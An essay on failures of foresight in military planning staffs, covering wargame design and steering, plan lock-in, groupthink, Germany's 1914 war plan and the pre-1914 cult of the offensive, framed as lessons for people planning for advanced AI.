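# Failures of foresight in military planning staffs, and their lessons for AI strategy

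## How planning staffs work and how their foresight fails

A planning staff is a permanent body of officers that prepares war plans in peacetime. Its members study possible enemies, estimate how fast each could put an army into the field, and work out where their own troops should go and how to supply them. The model for such bodies was the Prussian, later German, Great General Staff. Seligmann (2019) recounts in *Pre-war Military Planning* that other European powers adopted the Prussian approach after Prussia's victories in the wars of 1864 to 1871, and that in the decades before 1914 all the great powers worked out how they would fight a major war on the continent. Historians have had a century to compare those plans with the wars that followed.

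People who plan for advanced AI have looked to this record because they too must commit money and people to prepare for a future without precedent. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most important work, and whatever may follow it. Some of these planners have also borrowed the military's tools, especially the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which participants play officials or companies facing an unfolding scenario.

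### Why armies came to need plans

Hamilton, in *War Planning*, dates war plans to the late nineteenth century and notes that Napoleon had none when he set out to conquer Europe. Commanders of his day marched their troops around, looked for the enemy and chose where to fight as opportunities arose. Armies later grew enormously, and their guns and supplies grew heavier. Most soldiers were now reservists, who had done their service and gone home. Before an army could fight, it had to mobilise, which meant calling up these men, equipping them and carrying them to the frontier.

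Railways made it possible to mobilise in weeks, but only if staffs had worked out beforehand which train would carry which regiment along which line, because nobody could improvise such a timetable in the week a war broke out. Before the war with Austria in 1866, the Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the war minister that he could assemble 285,000 men over five railway lines in twenty-five days. Austria had one line and would need forty-five days to assemble 200,000. By 1914, German staff officers and railway officials were revising a military timetable every year. They built it from standard trains of 110 axles, with up to forty men or eight horses to a freight car.

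A war plan sets out how to deploy and use forces in a particular war. It is shaped by doctrine, an armed force's official teaching on how to fight wars, so a staff that believes in attack will write plans for attacking. Mobilisation is the part of the plan that an army carries out first, often before fighting begins. Doctrine takes years to change because it is built into manuals, training and promotions, while a plan can change at the next yearly revision. Once mobilisation is under way and the trains are running, officers have only days or hours to change it.

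Every plan rests on planning assumptions, statements about the future that must be true for the plan to work, and staffs sometimes make them without noticing. In 1914 Italy's leaders had promised Germany an army on the Rhine and were considering attacks on France through the Alps and in Provence. Ninety per cent of Italy's coal came from Britain, and the most likely substitute was German coal. According to Hamilton, nobody had considered whether Germany could spare it, or which locomotives would haul it and by what route. Italy stayed neutral that August, so the oversight did it no harm.

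Planning before 1914 was continuous and often disorderly, with last-minute reversals, and Hamilton also warns against picturing "the plan" as a finished document ready for leaders to use. But even a plan that officers revise every year can leave them no alternative to it.

### How a wargame runs

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides under rules, without real forces. In 1824 the Prussian army adopted the first modern wargame, *Kriegsspiel*, designed by a young officer named von Reisswitz. In the classic form, two teams sit apart and an umpire keeps a master map that neither team can see. The players write orders, and the umpire judges how real troops would carry them out and moves small blocks across the map. Each turn represents two minutes of battle. When the sides fight, the umpire rolls dice, works out the losses and tells each team only what its own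 troops could know. The umpire may also delay a message or give it to the opposing team.

In a lecture for British defence staff, Mouat (2025) calls a game "closed" if players see only part of the picture and "open" if everybody sees all the forces and knows all the rules. Most games fall somewhere between.

Games also differ in how the umpire reaches a result. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes free adjudication, which rests on the umpire's professional judgement, from rigid adjudication by fixed rules and data. In the semi-rigid form the umpire applies the rules but may overrule them, and in some games players and umpires agree on an outcome. A free umpire may favour a superior's plan without meaning to. Fixed rules look impartial but may contain outdated numbers. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College found that a computer model used in one large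 student game gave American-side aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure that programmers had set years before night-vision equipment arrived. The bias was unintentional and was discovered only because the players in charge of those aircraft kept complaining.

A wargame should include chance because chance affects real wars. The Ministry of Defence warns umpires not to nudge results towards the average, since a plan's weakness may show only under bad luck. After the game, players and umpires review what happened and why. Somebody has to take notes throughout, because players forget by the end why they made their decisions.

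People use some of these games to explore problems that nobody yet understands, and others for training. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit in Britain had players command convoy escorts while looking through a screen that hid the U-boats. The unit correctly concluded that the U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships to fire, rather than firing from outside the convoy. The original *Kriegsspiel* was a training game that taught young officers to write clear orders and make decisions with poor information.

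A third use of war games is to test a plan. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to move the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France had lost before British help could affect the outcome. The staff then reworked its mobilisation and transport plans.

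A wargame can serve more than one purpose, but the evidence it gives depends on its design. A single play can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, because other players or other dice rolls would have produced a different story. Some sponsors, the senior officials who commission games, instead want to acquaint people with an idea and help them understand it. CNA's *Sponsoring a Wargame*, a guide from an American research organisation, calls this "socializing" a concept and lists it among the legitimate aims of a game. This is harmless unless someone later cites the game as a test that the idea passed.

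### Lock-in, groupthink and the steered game

Plan lock-in occurs when preparation for one plan has removed the practical means of doing anything else. It can happen without anyone deciding to rule out the alternatives. Before 1914, many British officers disliked the "W.F." ("With France") scheme for sending the army to fight beside the French. But its champion, Henry Wilson, was Director of Military Operations, and Philips (2025) notes that he had it worked out in full while the alternatives remained sketches. In a crisis, a government can choose only among the plans that someone has prepared, whatever it may prefer. Germany went further in 1913, when its staff dropped the separate deployment against Russia (Stein 2021, *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*).

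The second fault is groupthink. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, William H. Whyte used the word in the 1950s to criticize conformity in American business. The psychologist Irving Janis later gave it its present meaning. His *Groupthink* defines it as the way people think when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that the members no longer weigh other courses of action realistically. Janis had studied the American decisions behind the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam.

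Janis found eight symptoms of groupthink. Members share an illusion of invulnerability and take risks they would otherwise avoid. They explain warnings away. They take their own morality for granted, and they stereotype the enemy as evil, weak or stupid. They put pressure on anyone who voices a doubt, and most of them censor themselves. Members take silence for consent, so everyone believes the group is unanimous. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader. Janis cites Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor. When his intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. Janis also cites Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, who wrote a strong memorandum against the Cuban landing and then said almost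 nothing in the meetings that approved it.

Retellings of Janis's account often omit that by groupthink he meant an unintentional suppression of doubt, in people who have internalized the group's norms. An officer who sees the flaw in a doctrine but keeps quiet for fear of his career does not fit that definition. Janis also had in mind small groups of a dozen or so people who liked one another and were under stress, whereas an army's doctrine is shared by thousands of officers, many of whom have never met. Doctrinal groupthink is therefore a looser idea. It means agreement on a doctrine that persists because members of the group discount or suppress contrary evidence, intentionally or not.

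Aldag (2022) objects in *Groupthink* that textbooks and journalists present even the narrow version of the theory as fact, although experiments have given it mixed support. Armed forces have still based remedies on it, including devil's advocates and red teams. A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they personally believe. A red team is a group told to act as the adversary or to attack a plan's reasoning.

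The steered wargame is the easiest of the three faults to define, though often hard to prove. Somebody with power over the game shapes the scenario, the rulings or the report to get the result they want. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by wargame designers at CNA and the US Naval War College, lists a "pre-ordained outcome" among the political causes of failure and "declaring victory", the habit of reporting that a game validated the concept, among the analytical ones. Rubel, whose essay the study reprints, describes a subtler method. The sponsor does the planning and evaluation beforehand, under controlled conditions, and the "game" is a discussion of the results among hand-picked guests. Rubel suggests that readers of a game report check whether it records events and decisions or only what the participants said.

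In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) traces pressure on wargames to the game director's own superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He describes a retired three-star officer who redesigned a game while it was under way, damaging the results that a serving four-star had asked for. He compares the problem to scientific fraud, whose perpetrators nearly always thought they already knew the answer, felt career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects an experiment to repeat exactly. All three conditions can hold in a wargame on an important question.

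Not every intervention is steering. Umpires overrule dice for good reasons, and sponsors may fairly ask for another run. When FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, gamed a merger with a rival's tank division, the players could not strike a deal and concluded that a different partner would suit the company better. The head of the firm, who had favoured the merger for two years, made them replay the game several times with new assumptions. The result was the same each time, and he eventually accepted it. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was a bad idea, an employee replied that it had been his idea. The replays would have been steering if he had stopped as soon as one favoured the merger.

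### Wrong forecasts, unheeded forecasts and failures to adapt

A planning staff may misjudge the future, one of its members may judge it correctly and be ignored, or the whole organisation may carry on as before after events have contradicted the plan. People call all three "failures of foresight", but better forecasting would fix only the first.

In 1914, Austria-Hungary's planners wrongly counted on beating Serbia before Russia could intervene in strength. The Russians entered Galicia, in the empire's north-east, sooner than expected, and the Austro-Hungarian army had to break off its Serbian campaign with Serbia undefeated.

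An unheeded forecast is a correct warning that existed inside the organisation but did not change its decision. In 1902–03, two Russian captains played a war game at the academy in St Petersburg that simulated a naval war with Japan. According to the report on the game, Japan's best opening would be a surprise attack on the Russian squadrons in the Far East, without a declaration of war. Japan attacked Port Arthur this way in February 1904. The umpire, Admiral Rozhestvensky, had seen the whole game but, according to the Ministry of Defence, seems to have ignored the report.

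German naval planners failed to adapt when a reasonable expectation stopped being true. They expected the Royal Navy to blockade the German coast at close range, as was its custom, and to lose ships there until the two fleets were nearer in strength. In 1912 the British switched to planning a distant blockade. Seligmann writes that the German naval staff had no answer to the change. When war came two years later, the fleet mostly stayed in port.

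An invented case combines all three. Suppose a country has a long open coast in the south and a hostile neighbour beyond a mountain pass in the north. Its staff forecasts an attack through the pass and writes every railway timetable to meet it. In a wargame, a captain playing the neighbour lands in the south instead. The umpire, who works for the plan's author, rules that a storm has sunk the captain's ships. The game's report records the plan as sound, but two years later the neighbour lands in the south.

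The staff's forecast was wrong, and the staff ignored the captain's correct one. For six days after the landing, the trains kept running north because no southern timetable existed and because the officers, whose training had all taught them that the pass was the decisive place, took the landing for a feint. Doctrinal groupthink and plan lock-in each explain part of this failure to adapt. The steered war game had removed the staff's one chance to discover its error in time.

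### Disasters as a sample

Cases like these are more persuasive than they should be, because people collect them for having ended badly. Janis chose fiascos and found groupthink in all of them. But if cosy, unanimous groups made eighty of a hundred decisions, quarrelsome groups made the other twenty, and a tenth of each kind ended in disaster, eight of the ten disasters would come from cosy groups. A historian who read only the files on the disasters would find groupthink in 80 per cent of them and blame it, although it had made no difference. To show that a habit causes failure, researchers also need cases in which the habit was present and things went well, but people seldom write books about those. Weuve and colleagues had the same problem with wargames. They began by recalling games that had gone wrong and extrapolating from them, and conceded that this method had limits.

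Success stories are no more reliable. The Ministry of Defence, which wants its officers to play more wargames, credits Grierson's 1905 game with helping to bring about the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had already signed in April 1904.

Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. After Japan attacked Port Arthur, the report that had described such an attack stood out from the other papers of its year, and ignoring it looked like negligence. Before the attack, it was one forecast among many, and nobody could act on them all because guarding against one danger took ships and men away from another. Judging Rozhestvensky fairly would require knowing what other warnings reached the Russian navy in those years, including those about attacks that never came.

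## Germany's war plan and the decision of August 1914

In August 1914 Germany went to war over a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in which Russia had taken Serbia's side. Germany's first large operation was to invade Belgium, which had no part in the quarrel. It did so because its General Staff had spent years preparing to attack France by that route, and in 1913 had stopped preparing to open a war anywhere else. This is the best-known case of plan lock-in, though historians still disagree about how much of the disaster the lock-in explains.

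### A memorandum for a war with one enemy

Alfred von Schlieffen was chief of the General Staff from 1891 until the end of 1905. Soon after he took office, France and Russia became allies, and he had to plan for a war on two fronts against armies that together outnumbered his own. He proposed to beat one enemy before the other was ready. He chose to attack France first because its army had much less room to retreat than Russia's, which could always withdraw into the interior.

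Schlieffen set out the attack in a memorandum of December 1905, which he left to his successor. In the English translation, *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, he argued that a direct assault had little chance of success because the French had fortified their German border from Belfort to Verdun. The German army should instead go round the northern end of the fortresses, through Luxembourg, Belgium and the southern Netherlands, and enter France where the defences were thin. He assigned about thirty-five corps (a corps had up to 40,000 men) to this sweep and only five to the stretch of border in Lorraine. The five were to keep as many French troops as possible busy while the right wing came round behind them. If the French held out on the river Oise, the right wing would pass west and south of Paris and push them back against their own fortresses and the Swiss frontier.

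According to Stein, Germany planned to destroy the French army within around forty days of mobilisation and then send the troops east by train. The memorandum does not contain this figure. The American historian Terence Zuber notes that the map in the file, which he dates to 1911, shows the timing of the march only as far as the Somme, on the thirty-first day. He estimates that the right wing would have needed until about the fifty-first day to get round Paris. Forty days looks more like the time Germany had before Russia completed its slow mobilisation than the result of a calculation about French roads.

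Schlieffen himself wrote that the Germans would be "too weak" to carry on beyond Paris, and he asked for at least eight new corps, which did not exist. He expected an endless war if the French escaped behind the Marne and the Seine. Yet he advised his successors to change the operation "as little as possible" if the French did something unexpected.

Schlieffen assumed on the first page of his memorandum that France could not count on effective Russian help. That was fair in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but it made the memorandum a plan for fighting France alone. Stein notes that nobody worked out the second half of a two-front war, the campaign in the east after France had fallen. According to Hamilton, nobody had planned what to do if the first half failed either.

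### The Netherlands and Liège

Helmuth von Moltke, a nephew of the Moltke who had planned the war of 1866, succeeded Schlieffen. He kept the sweep through Belgium but strengthened the left wing because he expected the French to attack in Lorraine. The ratio of the right wing to the left fell from seven to one to about three to one, according to Draper's *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*. Moltke also feared a long war and a British blockade, so he decided to leave the Netherlands neutral as a "windpipe" through which Germany could go on trading.

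Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands left his right wing little room to advance, as Annika Mombauer explains in her chapter of *The Schlieffen Plan* (edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014). Schlieffen's right wing could have crossed Dutch territory and gone around the Belgian fortress of Liège. Moltke's had to squeeze some 600,000 men, with their horses and supplies, through a gap a few kilometres wide between the German city of Aachen and the Dutch border. Liège lay directly ahead, and the armies would need its railways. The staff decided to seize it by surprise, at first on the eleventh day of mobilisation and in later versions of the plan by the fifth. The troops would have to move within hours of the mobilisation order, if possible before any declaration of war.

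Joffre, the French commander, could mobilise his army and hold it back until he saw what the Germans did, and in 1914 he did so. Moltke's plan required German soldiers to enter a neutral country almost as soon as Germany mobilised, so diplomats had no time to use the mobilisation as a threat and then settle. Moltke had made a prudent change to the plan to help Germany survive a long war, but it removed the few days in which a government might still have avoided one.

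### The cancelled eastern deployment

The Russian army recovered faster than Schlieffen had expected. From about 1910 German intelligence saw that Russia could mobilise more quickly, helped by new railways in Russian Poland. Germany's plan depended on the interval between its first attack in the west and the arrival of the Russians in strength in the east, which was shrinking. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany would have hardly any prospect of winning.

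In 1912, in his last memorandum, the retired Schlieffen still maintained that Russian troops would wait for the outcome in France before marching. Moltke disagreed, writing in the margin that France and Russia would mobilise at the same time and both would be Germany's enemies.

Until April 1913, the German staff also kept a second plan up to date, the Great Eastern Deployment, which would have sent most of the army against Russia and left a smaller force to hold the French. According to Zuber, the 1900–01 version assigned 44 divisions to the east and 24 to the west. The staff stopped preparing the eastern timetable when the 1913 planning year began.

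Moltke's reason, which he had written in Schlieffen's margin, was that an eastern deployment made sense only if France stood aside, at least at first, and he no longer believed that it would. Georg von Waldersee, an officer who said he had helped draw up the deployment, later explained that the staff wanted to avoid "half measures", since Germany could be strong in only one place.

This forecast was reasonable, and updating a plan that nobody expected to use took a great deal of work. But the second timetable had also been a safeguard in case Moltke was wrong about France. He kept some protection against being wrong about Russia, since the surviving plan included the question of where in the west to send the Eighth Army, which guarded East Prussia, if Russia stayed out of the war. It had no similar provision for a war in which France stayed out.

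Faster Russian mobilisation strengthened the staff's commitment to attacking France first. Because Germany would have less time in the west, Moltke thought he needed more troops there at once, which left fewer for an alternative.

### The exchange of 1 August

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II had already signed the order to mobilise when a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It reported that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would guarantee French neutrality. The ambassador had misunderstood some vague remarks. The Kaiser was delighted and called Moltke back.

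In a 2013 HistoryNet article, Peter Tsouras gives the familiar version of what followed. The Kaiser declared that the whole army could now march east. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the arrangements had taken a year, and that changing them would produce a disorganised mob without supplies. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer."

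The wording comes mainly from recollections that Moltke wrote in November 1914, after he had lost his command. His widow published them in 1922. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, calls her edition "thoroughly unreliable". The widow chose what to print and changed some of it, at a time when Germans were disputing the charge that they had caused the war. The remark about the uncle is still probably genuine, because it insulted Moltke and neither he nor his widow had any reason to invent it.

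The blog Weapons and Warfare also quotes a message that the Kaiser sent to London that evening. He wrote that he could not countermand the mobilisation, for "technical reasons", but that if Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army he would leave France alone and "employ my troops elsewhere". The message confirms that the Kaiser wanted to call off the attack on France and that somebody had told him the trains could not stop, though it does not confirm any of Moltke's sentences. Within hours London had cleared up the misunderstanding, and the march west went ahead.

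Moltke's answer about the trains became a matter of professional honour. In 1925 Hermann von Staab, a general from the staff's railway department, published a short book of tables and maps to show that the railways could have moved four armies to the eastern front. Tsouras gives Staab's figures as a million men in ten days. Writers on 1914 often cite Wilhelm Groener, who ran the field railways during the war, for the same claim. Both men had a stake in the question. Staab took Moltke's answer as a slur on his department, and Groener was the leading figure among the officers who blamed Moltke for losing the war.

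Staab may well have been right that the trains could have run, but he worked out his schedule at leisure, and the Kaiser needed one that night. Tsouras says that Moltke had a carefully prepared eastern plan and did not mention it, but by then the staff had not updated that plan for sixteen months. Zuber's description of the 1900–01 deployment gives another reason for caution. Only three railway lines served it, the troops would have arrived hardly sooner than the Russians, and most of them would have got off along the Vistula, well short of the frontier. "It cannot be done" was probably an exaggeration, but nobody had prepared to do it, and that left the Kaiser with only one plan.

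Moltke would have objected even if the staff had kept an eastern timetable. In notes from the same day, he recorded that the Foreign Office had told him years earlier that France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. He had very little faith in this, and had replied that Germany would have to declare war on France at once if its attitude was in doubt. The staff had dropped the eastern timetable because Moltke thought a war against Russia alone could not happen. When the Kaiser believed for a few hours that it could, Moltke had no timetable for sending the army east and did not want to send it there.

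The march west lasted six weeks. The right wing passed east of Paris, and the French attacked its exposed flank on the Marne and forced it to retreat. Stein blames poor communications, exhausted troops and too few divisions, a shortage Schlieffen had warned of in 1905.

### Did the Schlieffen Plan exist?

Zuber, a former American infantry officer, argued in a 1999 article that Germany never had a Schlieffen Plan. He pointed out that the memorandum needed 96 divisions. The army had 72 in 1906, and in 1914 it put 68 on the western front. In his view, no chief of staff would base a real operation on at least 24 "ghost divisions". Schlieffen's exercises also supported Zuber's argument. In his last great wargame, in November and December 1905, Schlieffen played 42 days of a two-front war and stayed on the defensive on both fronts. He let the Russians and the French invade, then moved troops by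 rail to strike first one and then the other close to the German border. Zuber concluded that the memorandum was an argument for a larger army. After 1918, he says, retired officers presented it as a lost plan for victory so that they could accuse Moltke of spoiling it.

Replies appeared in the journal *War in History* for more than a decade, and Draper summarises the main ones. Terence Holmes argued that the memorandum grew out of Schlieffen's earlier thinking about an offensive in the west, and that the march round Paris was a contingency within it. Robert Foley traced a continuous development through Schlieffen's years in office, when the staff adapted two deployment plans each year, one concentrated on France and one more evenly balanced.

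Mombauer, in her chapter for Ehlert and colleagues, answers Zuber mostly from Moltke's papers. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that an offensive against France would require violating Belgian neutrality, and he did not present this as a response to anything the French might do. The staff was already planning the attack on Liège in 1910, although Zuber had explained it as a reaction to British warnings in 1912. Officers also did not need to invent Schlieffen's influence after the war. In September 1914, after the defeat on the Marne, the Bavarian general Karl von Wenninger wrote in his diary that Moltke's staff "could only turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film".

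Zuber was right that the memorandum was not a finished operations order, and Mombauer agrees that the plan of 1914 was Moltke's. She and Draper think "Moltke Plan" may be the better name. But the army's actions in August 1914 contradict the claim that Germany had no plan to attack France through Belgium. Much else cannot be known for certain, because an air raid in April 1945 burned the army archive at Potsdam.

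The long debate over Schlieffen has only limited bearing on the question of lock-in, because Moltke made the decisions that most limited Germany's options, on Liège and on the eastern deployment. If Zuber is right that Schlieffen never gave up the possibility of an offensive in the east, then it was Moltke who left Germany with only one plan.

### The navy's wargame of 1913

The German navy also had only one plan. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, had spent fifteen years building battleships for a decisive battle near the island of Heligoland. The plan depended on Britain blockading the German coast at close range, a strategy the British gave up in 1912.

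Stein reports that in 1913 the head of the naval staff, Hugo von Pohl, set up a wargame in which the German fleet attacked in British waters, the obvious alternative if the British would not come to Heligoland. In the game, the German fleet was annihilated.

A single play of the game was not proof, but nobody seems to have steered it, and it gave the navy more than a year's notice that the obvious substitute for its plan was likely to be ruinous. The navy did not produce a third plan. Submarines and minelayers looked useful against a distant blockade, but Tirpitz had long resisted building more of them. By 1913 he had the fleet he had chosen in 1898, and a new strategy would have needed different ships, which take years to build. The navy did not heed the game's result, though even an admiral who did would have had few means of acting on it. The army was no help, because the two services,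 Stein finds, had given no thought to how they might fight together.

### Timetables and choices

The strongest claim for the power of plans takes its name from A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969). Taylor argued that the statesmen of 1914 did not want a general war, but that mobilisation schedules meant to deter one drew them into it. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August*. *The Great War*, in The National Interest, calls her interpretation "mistaken" but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

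German leaders were under real time pressure. On 29 July Moltke (1914) wrote to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany's neighbours were getting ready and that its military situation was worsening by the day. But the letter was advice, and Bethmann Hollweg was free to reject it.

Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, made a different charge. He saw in German history a fatal contest between statecraft and soldiering, and judged that Schlieffen's plan had harmed German policy even more than Tirpitz's fleet had. He placed full responsibility on the politicians, who had accepted the plan without objecting to it or discussing its political consequences, though readers often remember his argument as an indictment of the generals.

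Stein goes further and doubts there was much of a contest. In peacetime the General Staff was the weakest of the army's leading bodies. For years, chancellors refused it money and men, and they rejected its calls for a preventive war, a war begun early because the enemy is growing stronger. Yet they explicitly approved its operational plans, including the march through neutral Belgium.

Hamilton, who wrote on the war's origins with Holger Herwig, also focuses on the decision-makers, arguing that a small group of leaders in each capital weighed the threats and chose war as their best option. Germany's leaders saw a chance to save Austria-Hungary, their most valued ally, and to break their encirclement by France and Russia before it tightened. Leaders turned to their war plans after making that choice.

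The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg doubts Taylor's thesis for two other reasons, which Robert Jervis sets out in the introduction to Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*. Trachtenberg finds that the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement, so there was little serious diplomacy for military schedules to overwhelm. He also argues that diplomacy and the approach to war were never separate, because governments compromise in a crisis out of fear of war. A state that wants concessions therefore has a reason to wait until the danger is acute, and Germany's late interest in a settlement might reflect hard bargaining rather than a loss of control.

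His critics in the same forum dispute his view of German responsibility, but they also doubt that timetables caused the war. Dale Copeland holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited one against Serbia, and so considers the order in which Germany and Russia mobilised a distraction. Stephen Schuker finds that only Germany's governing elite looked for an excuse to strike first. In *War by timetable?*, Stevenson (1999) questions Taylor's phrase and looks beyond the week of mobilisation to the preceding years, when the powers raced to build the railway lines.

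Taylor's critics are more convincing about why Germany went to war, but their case does not address the Kaiser's question of 1 August. The leaders who chose war had limited choices. Mombauer, who thinks that Moltke pressed for war and got what he wanted, also holds that the lack of an alternative deployment greatly reduced Germany's options at the end of July. If the staff had kept the eastern timetable, Germany would still have backed Austria-Hungary and fought Russia. But it could have done so without invading Belgium, and that invasion united a divided British cabinet in favour of war. France might have attacked anyway, as Moltke expected. Even then, Germany would have faced different enemies, or the same ones in a different order.

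Lock-in may also have strengthened the wish for war, because a staff whose only plan will stop working after a certain date has a reason to fight before then. "The sooner, the better," Moltke said of war in December 1912. Bethmann Hollweg conceded in February 1918 that the war had been "in a sense" preemptive, and recalled the military telling him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. But the wish predated the lock-in. Moltke's uncle had asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, when the General Staff's plans still gave it a choice of fronts.

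## The belief in attack before 1914

France and Russia, like Germany, planned to open a war by attacking. In August 1914 the French army advanced into Alsace and Lorraine, and the Russians invaded East Prussia and Austrian Galicia at the same time. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1984) counts the German, French and early Russian offensives as failures. The German offensive brought Britain into the war, the French one used up troops needed against the German right wing, and the Russians lost men and equipment they could have used against Austria-Hungary.

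Officers in all these armies knew that rifles and artillery had become far deadlier, and they had studied two recent wars in which such weapons killed attackers in great numbers. They still taught that the attacker had the advantage. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this belief was a principal cause of the First World War. Joffre, the French commander, used the same phrase, "le culte de l'offensive", in his memoirs.

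### Better rifles and a stronger belief

In the last two decades of the nineteenth century, every European army adopted a repeating rifle with smokeless powder. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* on 1914-1918-online, explains that soldiers could now fire faster and farther without giving away their position. Machine guns became reliable in the same years. A man in a trench could use these weapons while showing little more than his head, but his attackers had to cross open ground, where barbed wire slowed them. Railways also helped defenders, who could bring up reserves by train while the attackers walked.

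The belief in attack grew stronger over the same period. The elder Moltke had won by attacking in 1866 and 1870, but by 1890 he thought the defence had the advantage, and he proposed dividing the German army equally between the two fronts. Snyder reports that the staff refused to consider this proposal after Schlieffen took over in 1891. Until the 1880s France planned to defend its eastern border, and for the next two decades it planned to wait and counterattack. It turned to all-out attack only in 1911, and Russia followed around 1912.

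Officers had several arguments for attacking. One French captain held that it "doubles the energy of the troops", and British officers likewise thought that morale counted for more than firepower. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi reasoned that defenders would take longer to respond as armies grew, because large armies are slow to move. He conceded that the defence was stronger in a firefight but thought the attacker still had the advantage in the war as a whole. According to Van Evera, some Belgian officers wanted their small army to attack so that nobody would ignore it.

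The French also believed in attack because of their 75-millimetre field gun of 1897. It could fire about fifteen rounds a minute, and they expected it to cover the infantry as it advanced. Cosson thinks the gun encouraged recklessness and notes that French manoeuvres took little account of the fire that real defenders would return.

### How officers read the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars

Between 1899 and 1902, Boer farmers with Mauser rifles pinned down British infantry in South Africa and sometimes broke them. French officers disagreed about what this meant for Europe. Some treated the conflict as a small colonial war, while others feared that neither infantry nor artillery could show itself in a future battle. The British army had suffered the losses, yet one of its generals, W. G. Knox, still wrote that the defensive was "never an acceptable role to the Briton".

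The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was harder to dismiss. Foreign observers seldom saw any fighting, but they described battlefields that looked empty because everyone was hidden or dug in. Battles went on day and night for a week and settled little. At Port Arthur, Japanese infantry attacked in waves and died on the barbed wire.

The Japanese did most of the attacking in the Russo-Japanese War, and they won. Stein finds that German officers saw the victory as confirming their belief in the offensive, despite the losses. The German army also sensibly bought much more heavy artillery to break up strong defences. Schlieffen accepted that the defence had gained an advantage and concluded that attackers would have to try harder. In France, reports of the war unsettled an army that was already demoralised. Cosson suggests that officers could not accept a future of long, anonymous killing, and that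 they turned to the bayonet charge partly to escape the trenches.

RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) argues that Europe's generals misjudged what they knew about the Russo-Japanese War, contrary to the common view that they were simply ignorant of it. They credited Japan's victory to its willingness to attack, and treated its casualties as necessary or as a reason to train men with still more spirit. By that reasoning, almost no result short of a Japanese defeat would have counted against their belief in attack.

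### Foch's arithmetic

Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and later commanded the Allied armies, offered what he called a mathematical proof that better firearms help the attacker. Van Evera quotes it as an example of the cult's reasoning. Foch argued that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man has a rifle that fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

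The sums are correct, but they count bullets fired, when what matters is how many hit somebody. The defenders are lying behind cover, while the attackers are upright in the open. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits someone, compared with one in 500 of the attackers' bullets.

| Each minute | One shot per man | Ten shots per man |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets fired by 2,000 attackers | 2,000 | 20,000 |
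| Bullets fired by 1,000 defenders | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Foch's surplus, to the attack | 1,000 bullets | 10,000 bullets |
| Hits by the attackers | 4 | 40 |
| Hits by the defenders | 10 | 100 |
| Surplus of hits, to the defence | 6 | 60 |

The defenders now have the surplus, and the faster rifle increases it tenfold, as it did Foch's. A higher rate of fire multiplies whatever advantage a side already has, so Foch's calculation cannot show which side has it. Attackers with twice the numbers must shoot at least half as accurately as the defenders to land as many hits. The same number of losses is a smaller share of the larger force, but in this example the attackers still lose 5 per cent of their men in the first minute at ten shots a minute, while the defenders lose 4 per cent.

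Foch's argument was less crude than the version usually quoted. Foch's *The Principles of War* claims that better firearms strengthen "a cleverly conducted attack", a qualification that Van Evera leaves out. Foch assumed that a good general would gather more rifles and guns than the enemy at a chosen spot, which attackers often can do, and he warned that attackers would have to be more careful as they moved forward. But some officers had inferred from rifle-range results that attacks must fail, and Foch answered them with the battle of the Alma in 1854. The French had stormed heights there that looked impregnable, but the Russian defenders did not have repeating rifles.

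### Plan XVII

In 1911 the French commander-in-chief designate, General Victor Michel, proposed using reservists to help hold a defensive line along the Belgian border, where the main German attack came in 1914. Snyder recounts how Joffre and other senior officers used the ideas of Colonel de Grandmaison, the leading advocate of *offensive à outrance* (attack to the utmost), to discredit Michel, who lost his post that year. Joffre replaced him and received control of both the army's command and its planning, which the Republic had until then kept separate.

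Joffre's Plan XVII (1913–14) was mainly a scheme for concentrating the army near the eastern border, and it left him to decide where to fight. He later said he had no preconceived idea beyond "a full determination to take the offensive with all my forces assembled". France could not enter Belgium first without risking British support, so the obvious place to attack was the difficult ground of Lorraine. Joffre also wanted to attack when the Russians did, so that Germany would face two offensives at once.

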